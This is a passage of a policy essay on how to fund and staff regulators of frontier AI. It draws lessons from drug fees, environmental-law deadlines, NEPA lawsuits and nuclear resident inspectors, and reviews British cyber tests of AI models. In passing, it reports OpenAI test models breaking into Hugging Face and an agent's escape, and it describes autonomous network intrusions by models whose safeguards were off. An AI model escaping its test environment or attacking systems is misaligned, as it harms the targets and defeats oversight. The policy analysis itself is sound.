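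Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed federal legislation based on five principles. The second would require government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block commercial releases as well as internal training or use, through "a well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs analyst, calls the combined proposals close to a licence to train.

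They would work like a licence only if a developer had to wait for the tests before it could train or release a model. Developers would then have a reason to support the testers' budget, because they would want the testers to be numerous and quick. If a developer could go ahead until the government decided to step in, it would benefit if the testers never reached its model. The wording Stanton quotes, that the government "should have the ability to block" models, sounds strict but would fit either system.

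Covering training has a clear advantage over drug-style approval at the point of sale because it reaches models before they are released. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test had not been released. However, training is harder to police than sales. Pharmacies won't stock an unapproved drug, but a developer trains a model in private, so a regulator would need a way to know that training had begun.

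Requiring models to pass tests also works only if the tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Tests for cyber capability increasingly can. There is no agreed method of testing for loss of control, so an agency would have to either delay models without good evidence that they are dangerous or approve them based on their paperwork, as the chemicals agency did. It could start by requiring approval only for the dangers it knows how to measure.

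The White House may already be deciding which models are released. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, the federal government can withhold approval without a published test. This doesn't make developers want better evaluators, because a good evaluation may not get a model approved and they would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

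*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. The states may therefore matter more for the next two years. Amodei would let states go beyond federal law in most areas, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

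### Do fees buy influence?

Critics of the 1992 drug law said that it made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulated, according to Harvard Magazine. That dependence has grown. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each five-year renewal. For the first ten years, the agency could spend the fees on bringing drugs to market but not on monitoring them after approval, so taxes had to fund the work that might lead to a drug's withdrawal.

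In a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18 percent of the FDA's drug reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about it. There was no equivalent survey from before the fees began in 1992, so the result can't show that the fees were responsible. Regulators that charge no such fees also give way to industry. The FAA doesn't bill Boeing for certifying its planes, but its managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

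Fees are most dangerous when a firm can switch to another regulator and pay its fees there instead. American savings banks paid for their regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and could leave it by changing their type of licence. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's income. Senate investigators later found that the office had identified serious problems in the bank's mortgage lending year after year without forcing it to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

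A drug company can't choose a regulator other than the FDA, and it pays the application fee whether or not the agency approves its drug. The Gujarat factories, by contrast, could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. A compulsory AI levy would have the same protection against this as the FDA's fees, as long as developers had only one regulator. If a federal law let them choose between federal and state supervision, they could favour whichever was easier to satisfy.

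If approval protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would want it quickly and on easy terms, and would have less to fear from a mistake. Amodei argues that compliance with AI law should not shield a company from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees.

The small number of frontier developers is a harder problem to solve. Five companies would supply an AI regulator's entire income, and if the levy were proportional to revenue, one of them might pay half. Officials would know that a merger or bankruptcy could leave the regulator short of money. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the regulator's total budget for several years and requiring the remaining developers or the Treasury to cover any shortfall.

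## Automatic penalties for missed deadlines, and enforcement through the courts

Levies and approval regimes both need a regulator with enough staff. Legislatures have also tried two designs that depend less on the regulator. In the first, the law specifies what will happen if the agency does not act by a certain date. In the second, outsiders can sue when an agency or a company neglects a duty. American environmental law has used both since the 1970s, often because the EPA lacked the time, money or will to act.

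### Deadlines with nothing behind them

An ordinary statutory deadline orders an agency to act by a certain date but sets no penalty for missing it. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) found that the EPA had missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the act's 1990 amendments, 94 of them by more than two years. Federal agencies as a whole met only 27 percent of their deadlines for new rules, according to Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. A deadline still sped up a rule by about 100 days on average.

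Federal agencies met fewer than half of the deadlines set by Congress but almost 80 percent of those set by courts, according to the R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015). The gap probably overstates the effect of a court order, because a judge usually sets a deadline after years of delay, when the agency may already have done much of the work.

A judge can order only a specific action that the law requires, and can't tell the agency what to decide. That would probably rule out a suit over the federal AI testing centre's tasks, because the AI Action Plan only recommends them.

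### The hazardous waste law of 1984

In 1976 Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. The Carter administration made funding the programme a low priority, according to *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991), an account by an EPA lawyer. The agency missed the deadline and issued its main rules between 1980 and 1982 under a court order. The Reagan administration then delayed further rules, and a scandal over political favouritism hit senior EPA officials.

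Congress responded in 1984 with amendments so detailed that many passages resemble an agency's own regulations, according to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*. A senior official wrote in the EPA's magazine that the amendments contained 72 deadlines, 58 of which required action within two and a half years (EPA (1986)).

The central provision banned companies from disposing of hazardous waste on or under the ground, one group of wastes at a time. The EPA could avert the ban for a particular waste by setting a treatment standard, which specified how far a company had to reduce the waste's toxicity first. If the agency did nothing, a default took effect without any further decision. Lawyers call this kind of default a "hammer". The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets out the timetable:

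| Wastes | Deadline | Default if the EPA failed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| Liquids containing cyanide, heavy metals or PCBs, and some other wastes | July 1987 | Ban on land disposal |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | August 1988 | Landfills and waste ponds only if they met new design rules and the company certified that it had no practical alternative |
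| Second third | June 1989 | The same restrictions |
| All the rest | May 1990 | Ban on land disposal of every waste still without a standard |

Hill slightly overstates the EPA's record in reporting that it issued all its treatment standards on time. The agency missed some earlier deadlines, when the consequence was tolerable, but met the final one, when missing it would have triggered a complete ban. Its rules of June 1989 (EPA (1989)) and May 1990 both set standards for "soft hammer" wastes, whose earlier deadlines had passed and triggered only the milder restrictions. The EPA issued the last rule on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline.

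The agency expected the whole programme to require treatment of seven million tons of waste that companies had been disposing of at the surface and 34 million tons that they had been putting into deep wells (EPA 1990). The standards were binding, and companies had to pay for the treatment.

For wastes that the EPA listed as hazardous after 1984, the law set a six-month deadline but no automatic ban if the agency missed it. The EPA acknowledges in *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* that it did miss the deadline. An environmental group sued, and the EPA agreed to a schedule. That case and another led to four more sets of rules between 1991 and 1998. The same agency therefore did the same kind of work under the same law, with and without the threat of an automatic ban. The comparison is imperfect because six months was a much shorter deadline,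 and because work on the wastes facing a ban may have occupied staff who would otherwise have worked on the others.

Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's proposed rules would become final automatically if it missed its deadline. A case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the FDA substantially met the deadline but neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve some scientific questions. Another law withheld part of the budget of certain transport offices until they issued a rule. That would be a poor way to treat an agency that is late because it can't afford staff.

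The waste ban probably worked because it would have hurt the companies producing the waste. They needed the EPA to finish its rules, much as a drug company needs an approval. Congress also kept the ban tolerable by allowing extensions of up to two years where treatment plants did not yet exist. Some companies therefore had until May 1992 to comply with the rule the EPA issued on its 1990 deadline.

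### Hazardous air pollutants

From 1970 to 1990, the EPA set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants. It had to identify which substances posed unacceptable health risks before it could regulate them. In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 190 pollutants into the law and gave the EPA the easier task of finding out how well the cleanest plants in each industry controlled their emissions and requiring others to do about as well. For existing plants, the minimum standard was usually the average performance of the best 12 percent.

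This law also had an automatic penalty. If the EPA was 18 months late with a standard, each plant had to apply to its state for an individual limit. The final date was 15 May 2002, and the agency missed it for 56 categories of plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*. But the EPA had already issued a rule in April that gave plants two more years to file the detailed part of their applications. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. Pennsylvania DEP's table *Section 112(j) "MACT Hammer"* shows that some full applications later became due in May 2003 instead.

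Businesses estimated that the fallback, working out an individual limit for each plant, would cost $10,000 to $50,000 per plant. The Congressional Research Service multiplied this by 84,000 plants to get a total of $840 million to $4.2 billion. That total is probably too high, because GAO gives 84,000 as the number of major plants in the whole programme, including those that already had standards. Even so, a small saving from the $17 million a year the EPA was spending on writing the standards could have imposed a much larger cost on everyone else.

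The EPA finished the 96 rules for large plants in 2004, four years late, according to GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006). That was still far more than it had achieved in the previous 20 years. The list and the easier question probably explain most of this progress, since the agency missed so many of the deadlines. It met only 12 of the 303 air toxics requirements due by 2006 on time, according to Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006).

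Congress also told the EPA to assess the remaining health risk from each industry eight years after setting its standard. This is the duty most like evaluating an AI model, because it requires judging danger and not just comparing plants with the best ones. The agency's science advisers doubted that it had the data to make such assessments in a "credible manner". By November 2021, 93 of these reviews and the related technology reviews were overdue, almost half by more than five years, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022).

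Lawsuits eventually forced some of the overdue work. Senior EPA officials told GAO that outsiders who sued over missed deadlines largely set the programme's agenda. The programme's share of the EPA's clean-air funding fell from 18 percent or more in 2000–2003 to 12 percent in 2005. A court can make an agency prioritise one overdue rule, but without extra money the agency then has to neglect other work.

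### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in January 1970, relies on outsiders much more, because no agency enforces it. It requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the likely effects before they build, fund or license anything that would significantly affect the environment. The White House council that the act created can advise agencies but not stop them. NEPA doesn't mention lawsuits, so opponents of a project sue under the general law on challenging federal decisions.

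The Atomic Energy Commission's compliance with NEPA was at first almost purely symbolic. Its rules required an environmental statement with each application for a nuclear power plant, but the boards that heard the applications did not have to consider environmental issues unless somebody raised them. In July 1971 a federal appeals court rejected this arrangement in the *Calvert Cliffs* case, named after a plant on Chesapeake Bay. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the commission's reading "makes a mockery of the Act". The judges didn't need technical knowledge of reactors to see that the rules didn't require anyone to read the statements. The commission had to rewrite its rules, and other agencies learned that courts would enforce NEPA.

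Some projects changed a great deal. In 1970 a court used NEPA to halt the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline. The oil companies had planned to bury most of it, but hot oil in a buried pipe could have melted the frozen ground. More than half of the finished pipeline is above ground, though the lawsuit may not be the only reason, because government geologists had also criticised the original design. In 1973 Congress barred further NEPA suits against the pipeline, which shows that a legislature can block this kind of enforcement for a project it considers important enough.

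In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told a congressional committee "thank God for NEPA" because, he said, the process had kept the department from rushing into the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, also found that environmental impact statements influenced projects, partly because the threat of a lawsuit gave environmental staff more bargaining power.

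The law professor Bradley Karkkainen pointed out in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that agencies often reduce a project's harm to avoid writing a full environmental impact statement. The expense of these statements can thus protect the environment even if nobody reads them. But agencies rarely check whether the promised reductions worked.

These examples show that NEPA can change decisions, but not how often it does. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that an agency may choose a harmful project as long as it has properly considered the harm.

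### Defensive documents and the Seven County ruling

NEPA's regulations long set a recommended limit of 150 pages for an environmental impact statement, or 300 for an unusually complex project. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged about 660 pages. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average.

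Litigation is a plausible reason for the length. An agency may lose in court if it leaves out an effect, but including a trivial one only takes more time. Officials often say they are trying to make a statement "litigation-proof". Other laws and more complicated projects also add pages, so lawsuits can't explain all of the growth. Agencies won about 80 percent of NEPA cases in the appeals courts from 2013 to 2022, according to the Breakthrough Institute, which wants faster permits.

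Even long environmental impact statements contained forecasts that were hard to check. In the 1980s, the political scientist Paul Culhane and colleagues compared 239 forecasts from 29 statements with what happened. Fewer than a third were clearly close to the actual result, but few were clearly wrong, because many were too vague to test.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court sharply limited this kind of review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had published a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that it had not adequately examined the effects of extra drilling in the basin and of refining the oil at its destination. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with three justices giving narrower reasons.

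The majority told courts to defer substantially to an agency's choices about how much detail to include and which effects to study. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells. A flawed statement doesn't automatically invalidate a project unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to reject it. Opponents can still sue when an agency writes no statement or ignores an obvious effect of the project itself, so the basic protection from *Calvert Cliffs* survives. But opponents have lost much of their power to make an agency look harder at a subject it has already covered. Agencies may write shorter statements as a result, though they also face less legal risk if they publish a superficial one.

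### Why legislatures rely on private lawsuits

In *The Litigation State* (2010), the political scientist Sean Farhang argues that Congress turns to private lawsuits when it can't rely on agencies to enforce its laws. A Congress that distrusts the president has little control over how the president's officials use their powers, but it can encourage private lawsuits by offering damages or making a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees. These incentives continue under the next president and need no annual budget for inspectors. Farhang found that Congress added them more often when the president belonged to the opposing party.

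The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is one of Farhang's main examples. Its supporters needed Republican votes, and Republicans objected to a strong federal agency policing employers. The compromise left the new agency weak and allowed employees who won in court to recover their legal fees. This produced an enormous amount of litigation, including the cases in which judges accepted employers' grievance procedures without asking whether they worked. Private lawsuits alone therefore don't prevent symbolic compliance.

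From January, a Democratic Congress and a Republican president will fit Farhang's description, but the president can veto a bill that relies on lawsuits as easily as one that relies on an agency.

### Who can enforce the AI laws

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing or false safety report. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Employees who work on catastrophic risk can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, and can recover their legal fees if they win. This protects some of the people most likely to know that a test never took place, but they can sue only over how the company treated them, not over the missing test.

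California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026, despite his office's silence over the Midas Project's complaint. His office had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also alleges deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

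Public nuisance is a very old legal doctrine against activities that endanger a community. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now calls a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A large prosecutor's office can evidently act within months without a specialised AI regulator. But Hugging Face had already detected this break-in, and prosecutors have no such starting point with a model that nobody has tested properly.

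A legislature could let members of the public sue over missing evaluations, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury. People who live beside a proposed railway can usually show one, while someone who faces the same tiny risk of an AI catastrophe as everybody else probably can't. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, so California could let any resident sue.

Such suits would probably work best against a developer that had published no assessment, since a judge could easily verify that. Judging whether a biological weapons test measured anything useful would be much harder, and the evidence could include details that nobody should publish. Developers would also have a reason to write longer and vaguer reports. Their safety frameworks already promise only that they "may consider" drastic steps, and the threat of suits from thousands of possible plaintiffs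 would be unlikely to lead them to make firmer promises.

### A default for models nobody has evaluated

None of the main AI laws restricts a model because a public evaluator has failed to test it. A hammer provision for AI would impose that restriction automatically if the evaluator missed its deadline.

Suppose a law gave a public testing centre 60 days to evaluate a new frontier model and publish the results. If the centre missed the deadline, the developer could not publish the model's weights. It could offer the model only through its own servers, to customers whose identity it had checked, with safeguards against biological and cyber misuse switched on. If the centre still had no results after another 60 days, the developer would have to stop adding customers. As in the waste law, the restrictions would start mild and become stricter, and the centre could get one short extension if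 the necessary tests did not yet exist.

A complete ban would be more forceful but would cost developers far more. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a week's delay cost a large developer about €29 million, so 60 days would cost about €250 million, nearly three times the estimated annual cost of a fully equipped American testing centre. Developers would then have as strong a reason to lobby for repeal as for more testers. The milder default would cost most developers less, because they already sell access through their own servers. It would most affect developers that publish their weights, and the researchers and small companies that build on those weights.

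Restricting releases could help or harm national security. It would give software companies time to fix flaws before attackers could use a new model to find them, but it could also keep the model from defenders while foreign developers continued their work. The Trump administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea, and Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)). A limit on releases would also still let a developer use an untested model internally.

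An automatic penalty can force an agency to decide, but doesn't ensure that it decides well. A testing centre that faced blame for holding back a popular model might approve it after a few easy tests. The law could make this harder by lifting the restrictions only after the centre publishes results from specified tests that outsiders could repeat. Such tests are feasible for much of cyber capability, but not yet for loss of control.

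For dangers that nobody can yet measure, legislators could follow the air pollution law and require every developer to match the best safeguards already in use. The law's usual formula, based on the best-performing 12 percent of plants, would need changing, because 12 percent of five developers is less than one company. Its rule that a new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant would fit better. Under Stelling and colleagues' scoring of safety frameworks, the median developer would triple its score by copying its peers' best practices. A developer could still copy the promises without carrying them out, so somebody would have to check that it kept them.

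## Expert staff inside government

A government can also employ evaluators directly. They need expertise and enough standing in their department that colleagues can't ignore them. The closest example to a controlled comparison comes from American privacy law, where two departments had the same duty to assess much the same technology but staffed the work very differently.

### One privacy duty in two departments

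The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment before they buy or build a computer system that holds personal information. White House guidance requires the assessment to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain the final choice. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* compares how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security handled this duty when both planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Officials can read these chips without touching them, but a stranger with the right equipment might be able to read them too.

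The State Department's page-and-a-half assessment of its electronic passport did not mention the radio chip or identify any privacy risk. Officials had discussed unauthorised reading of the chip as early as January 2003, but the department did not request tests until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. Privacy experts and foreign governments had also warned the department, according to *Documents Show U.S. Ignored Security and Privacy Warnings On Passports*, a press release from the ACLU, a civil liberties group. After public criticism, the department added shielding, a locking code and encryption, and the passports came out a year late.

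The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry. Its two privacy assessments, of eight and 33 pages, explained how the data would move and charted the threats and countermeasures. The department's privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and later versions reflected their comments. In 2007 the department dropped the chips because they could not track who had left the country, which was their main purpose. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessments helped expose this problem, though the department's field tests and congressional auditors had also found it.

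The Department of Homeland Security had the first privacy officer whose post Congress created by statute. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the first to hold it, reported directly to Secretary Tom Ridge. She hired lawyers and technologists, placed privacy specialists inside the operating units, and kept the department and the White House from editing most of her office's reports. At the State Department, by contrast, privacy was one of many responsibilities of the assistant secretary for administration, a post that was vacant for more than a year from 2005.

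Bamberger and Mulligan also credit an outside committee of experts that questioned Homeland Security officials. But the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005, after it had published both assessments, so the committee can't explain their quality.

The departments differed in other ways too. Homeland Security was new and had few settled habits, and Ridge personally supported the privacy office. The State Department was following an international passport standard, which probably left it fewer choices. With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of the staff from these other influences. Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation of Homeland Security's success also comes partly from interviewing O'Connor Kelly, who ran the privacy office.

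Completion figures would have wrongly ranked the State Department above Homeland Security. In the government's figures for fiscal 2006, Homeland Security lacked a proper assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, among the worst results of any agency. The State Department reported completing 151 percent of its assessments, apparently because it counted them differently. The figures also show that Homeland Security's good work on visitor forms was far from typical of the department, even though it had a strong privacy office.

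The office weakened after O'Connor Kelly resigned. The post stayed empty for ten months, the next officer had little experience of privacy policy, and a new secretary moved authority to a central policy office. The outside committee drafted a report critical of radio chips, which alarmed the units that planned to use them and the companies that sold them. The committee then put off adopting it, one member wrote in the Cato Institute's *Should Government Identity Documents Use RFID?*

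Some of this practice continued. According to Senate testimony by the digital rights group CDT (2008), Homeland Security's assessments were still 25 to 35 pages long, while most of the State Department's were only one or two. Two pages leave little room for an analysis of risk, although length is a poor measure of quality, as environmental impact statements show.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

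The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and places its experts inside the companies they check. Every American nuclear power plant has at least two full-time government inspectors, according to the NRC. The inspectors read control room logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from employees.

Before 1978, NRC inspectors travelled to reactors from regional offices. A trial from 1974 to 1976 found that basing them near reactors made better use of their time (Callan, 1997, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*). The NRC wanted inspectors who knew each plant, could verify its performance for themselves and could respond quickly in an emergency. It considered keeping an inspector in every control room around the clock but chose ordinary full-time posts.

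The programme started slowly. By September 1979 the NRC had 40 inspectors on site, short of its target of 49, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident at Three Mile Island that March. But the accident also sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had an inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

Congress worried that inspectors who saw the same people every day would lose their objectivity, so the NRC limited each posting to three years. It also discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. It raised the limit to five years in 1981 and later to seven, largely for financial reasons. Inspectors were losing thousands of dollars each time they moved house, and many quit. The seven-year limit began as a budget cut that the NRC expected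 would save $1.75 million.

By the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was struggling to keep inspectors long enough. If everyone stayed for the full five years, inspectors would have been at their plants for an average of about two and a half years at any given time. In November 1997, the average was 2.1 years for senior inspectors and 1.4 for the rest. In fiscal 1997, 22 percent of inspectors left the programme, twice the share in fiscal 1994, even though the NRC had put them on a special pay scale. The NRC often sent trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, before they had qualified.

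The industry pays most of the NRC's costs through service fees and annual fees, though the law excludes some costs from recovery, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The service fees include charges for inspections. But the inspectors draw a government salary, and a plant can't choose or dismiss them, as the polluting factories in Gujarat could with their auditors.

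Inspectors who live near a plant can still miss a problem, and headquarters can still fail to act on one. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked there and saw signs of the leak without recognising what they meant. The NRC had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely out of concern for the owner's finances. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, accuses the NRC of leaving some serious safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

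Resident inspectors for AI would be cheap because there are few frontier developers. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of each post at $350,000 a year, so two inspectors at each of five companies would cost $3.5 million a year. Inspectors could watch evaluations as they ran, which might have helped OpenAI notice its agent's escape in July. None of the main AI laws provides for such inspectors. Like the inspectors at Davis-Besse, they would also need specialists to call on and superiors willing to order a delay.

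### The experts the FDA borrowed

An agency that can't hire enough experts can contract with outside ones. The 1962 law required the FDA to check older drugs for effectiveness, but the agency had far too few people to do it. In 1966 it contracted the work to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. The academy's research arm, the National Research Council, published the results as the *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969).

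Thirty panels of specialists judged every claim for every drug separately, making tens of thousands of decisions, according to *Organized Collections*, the National Academy of Sciences' guide to its archives. *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969) reports that the review covered 80 percent of the medicines Americans used. A significant share of these products had at least one claim that the manufacturer could not substantiate.

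The panels took about three years, but the FDA needed another 15 to act on most of their findings. After a panel's verdict, the FDA still had to take the drug off the market itself, and manufacturers could demand hearings and go to court. Upjohn fought the removal of Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics, until a federal appeals court upheld it in 1970.

The FDA was also slow even when nobody was obstructing it. The American Public Health Association sued over the delay, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered the agency to finish within four years. The Supreme Court made the work easier the following year by ruling that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company with no adequate studies to present. The agency still missed the judge's deadline by years.

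The lawsuit had a good chance of succeeding because the 1962 law required drugs to be effective and the panels' reports appeared in the Federal Register, so anyone could see which drugs had failed and were still on sale.

### Research centres for AI

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar use of outside experts to check the cyber threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres are independently run and work for a sponsoring agency on long contracts. The four named in the proposal, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already have technical staff, secure buildings and experience of AI or cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

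The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. This is an advantage over private auditors, but the centres do depend on the government. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sponsors one of the four, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor may hesitate to report that its sponsor has set the threshold in the wrong place.

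The drug panels also had two advantages that these centres would lack. The threshold is classified, so outsiders would not see a finding and could not ask a court to enforce it. Developers also don't have to take part or hold back a model that fails. The centres would probably improve the government's knowledge, which is useful, but the public could not tell whether anyone had acted on it. Adding an assessor also takes time, as the proposal acknowledges, and the order gives the government only 30 days with a model.

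CAISSI, the federal testing centre, already gets help from industry. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it built through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. These ties don't necessarily make the test bad, but CAISSI needs chemists, either its own or another agency's, to judge the test's quality.

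### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has money and expert staff but no legal power over developers, the opposite of an unfunded mandate. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute is a research organisation inside the science department.

The institute recruits directly from AI companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. In 2025 the institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, more than half of it an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. The companies still pay far more, so the institute also relies on people who want to do this work for its own sake.

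The British institute has more influence than its legal position suggests. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for three of their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is only a rough comparison, because developers choose what to list.

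The institute's best demonstration of what a funded staff can establish came on 1 December 2026. It had built a practice network called Zero Energy, modelled on that of a well-protected company, to see whether an AI model could break in by itself. The work took five months, reports Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A security firm, SpecterOps, helped to build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a weakness for the model to find, but the institute put none in this one. It then tested three OpenAI models:

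| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

According to the institute, both Astra models did original security research during their attacks. They tested their own ideas about how to get in, and wrote or fixed software when they needed it, which no model had been seen to do on the institute's earlier networks. The results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

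The test had limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The models also ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off when measuring the extent of a danger, since somebody may find a way around them.

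In September, the private assessor Irregular had reached a more reassuring conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two organisations used different targets, so both findings could be correct, but anyone who had read only Irregular's report would have underestimated what the model could do to a well-protected network. Irregular also found that the model evaded detection only about half the time, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy could not test evasion because it had nobody watching for intruders.

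The AI Security Institute can't make a developer hand over a model, switch off its safeguards, fix a flaw or delay a release. Its Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, and the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that it expects to test other developers' models in future. The institute had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before the launch, and OpenAI released the model with its safeguards on. After the results came out, Britain's cyber security centre told organisations to review their defences. The possible victims had to act because no British body could require anything of OpenAI.

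A legal right of access would solve part of this problem. It might also make developers more guarded, since some may be open with the institute because it can't punish them. But Anthropic's refusal to submit a model in September suggests that the institute can't rely much on goodwill either.

### Can software replace the staff?

If AI can write most of a developer's code, it could perhaps run a regulator's tests as well. Part of the job is already very cheap. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attacks on Zero Energy used about $2,000 of computing in total. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Such a small centre could hardly have done that many if people did everything by hand.

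Software can also look for weaknesses that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes "intensive automated red-teaming", in which software attacks a model's safeguards in many different ways. The software found ways around the safeguards that worked on many kinds of request, and OpenAI used these to improve its defences. In OpenAI's tests of such attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

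In the earlier example with invented numbers, four reviewers could review only two of 20 filings because each filing took 1,500 hours of work. If software cut the human work to 300 hours per filing, they could review ten, which would raise a filing's chance of review from 10 to 50 percent without new staff.

Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a standard test of hacking ability. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't show how much more the model could do, or whether its successor is more dangerous. In May the Institute for Progress assumed that a good set of tests could run for many years before needing major updates, so the people who built it could move on to other work. Models solved the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, the first time they tried.

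Someone therefore has to keep building new tests. If six people had worked full-time on Zero Energy for five months (the real number is not public), it would have taken 30 person-months. An office of four has 48 person-months in a year. AI could also speed up test building, but the most capable assistants come from the companies whose models the office is supposed to test.

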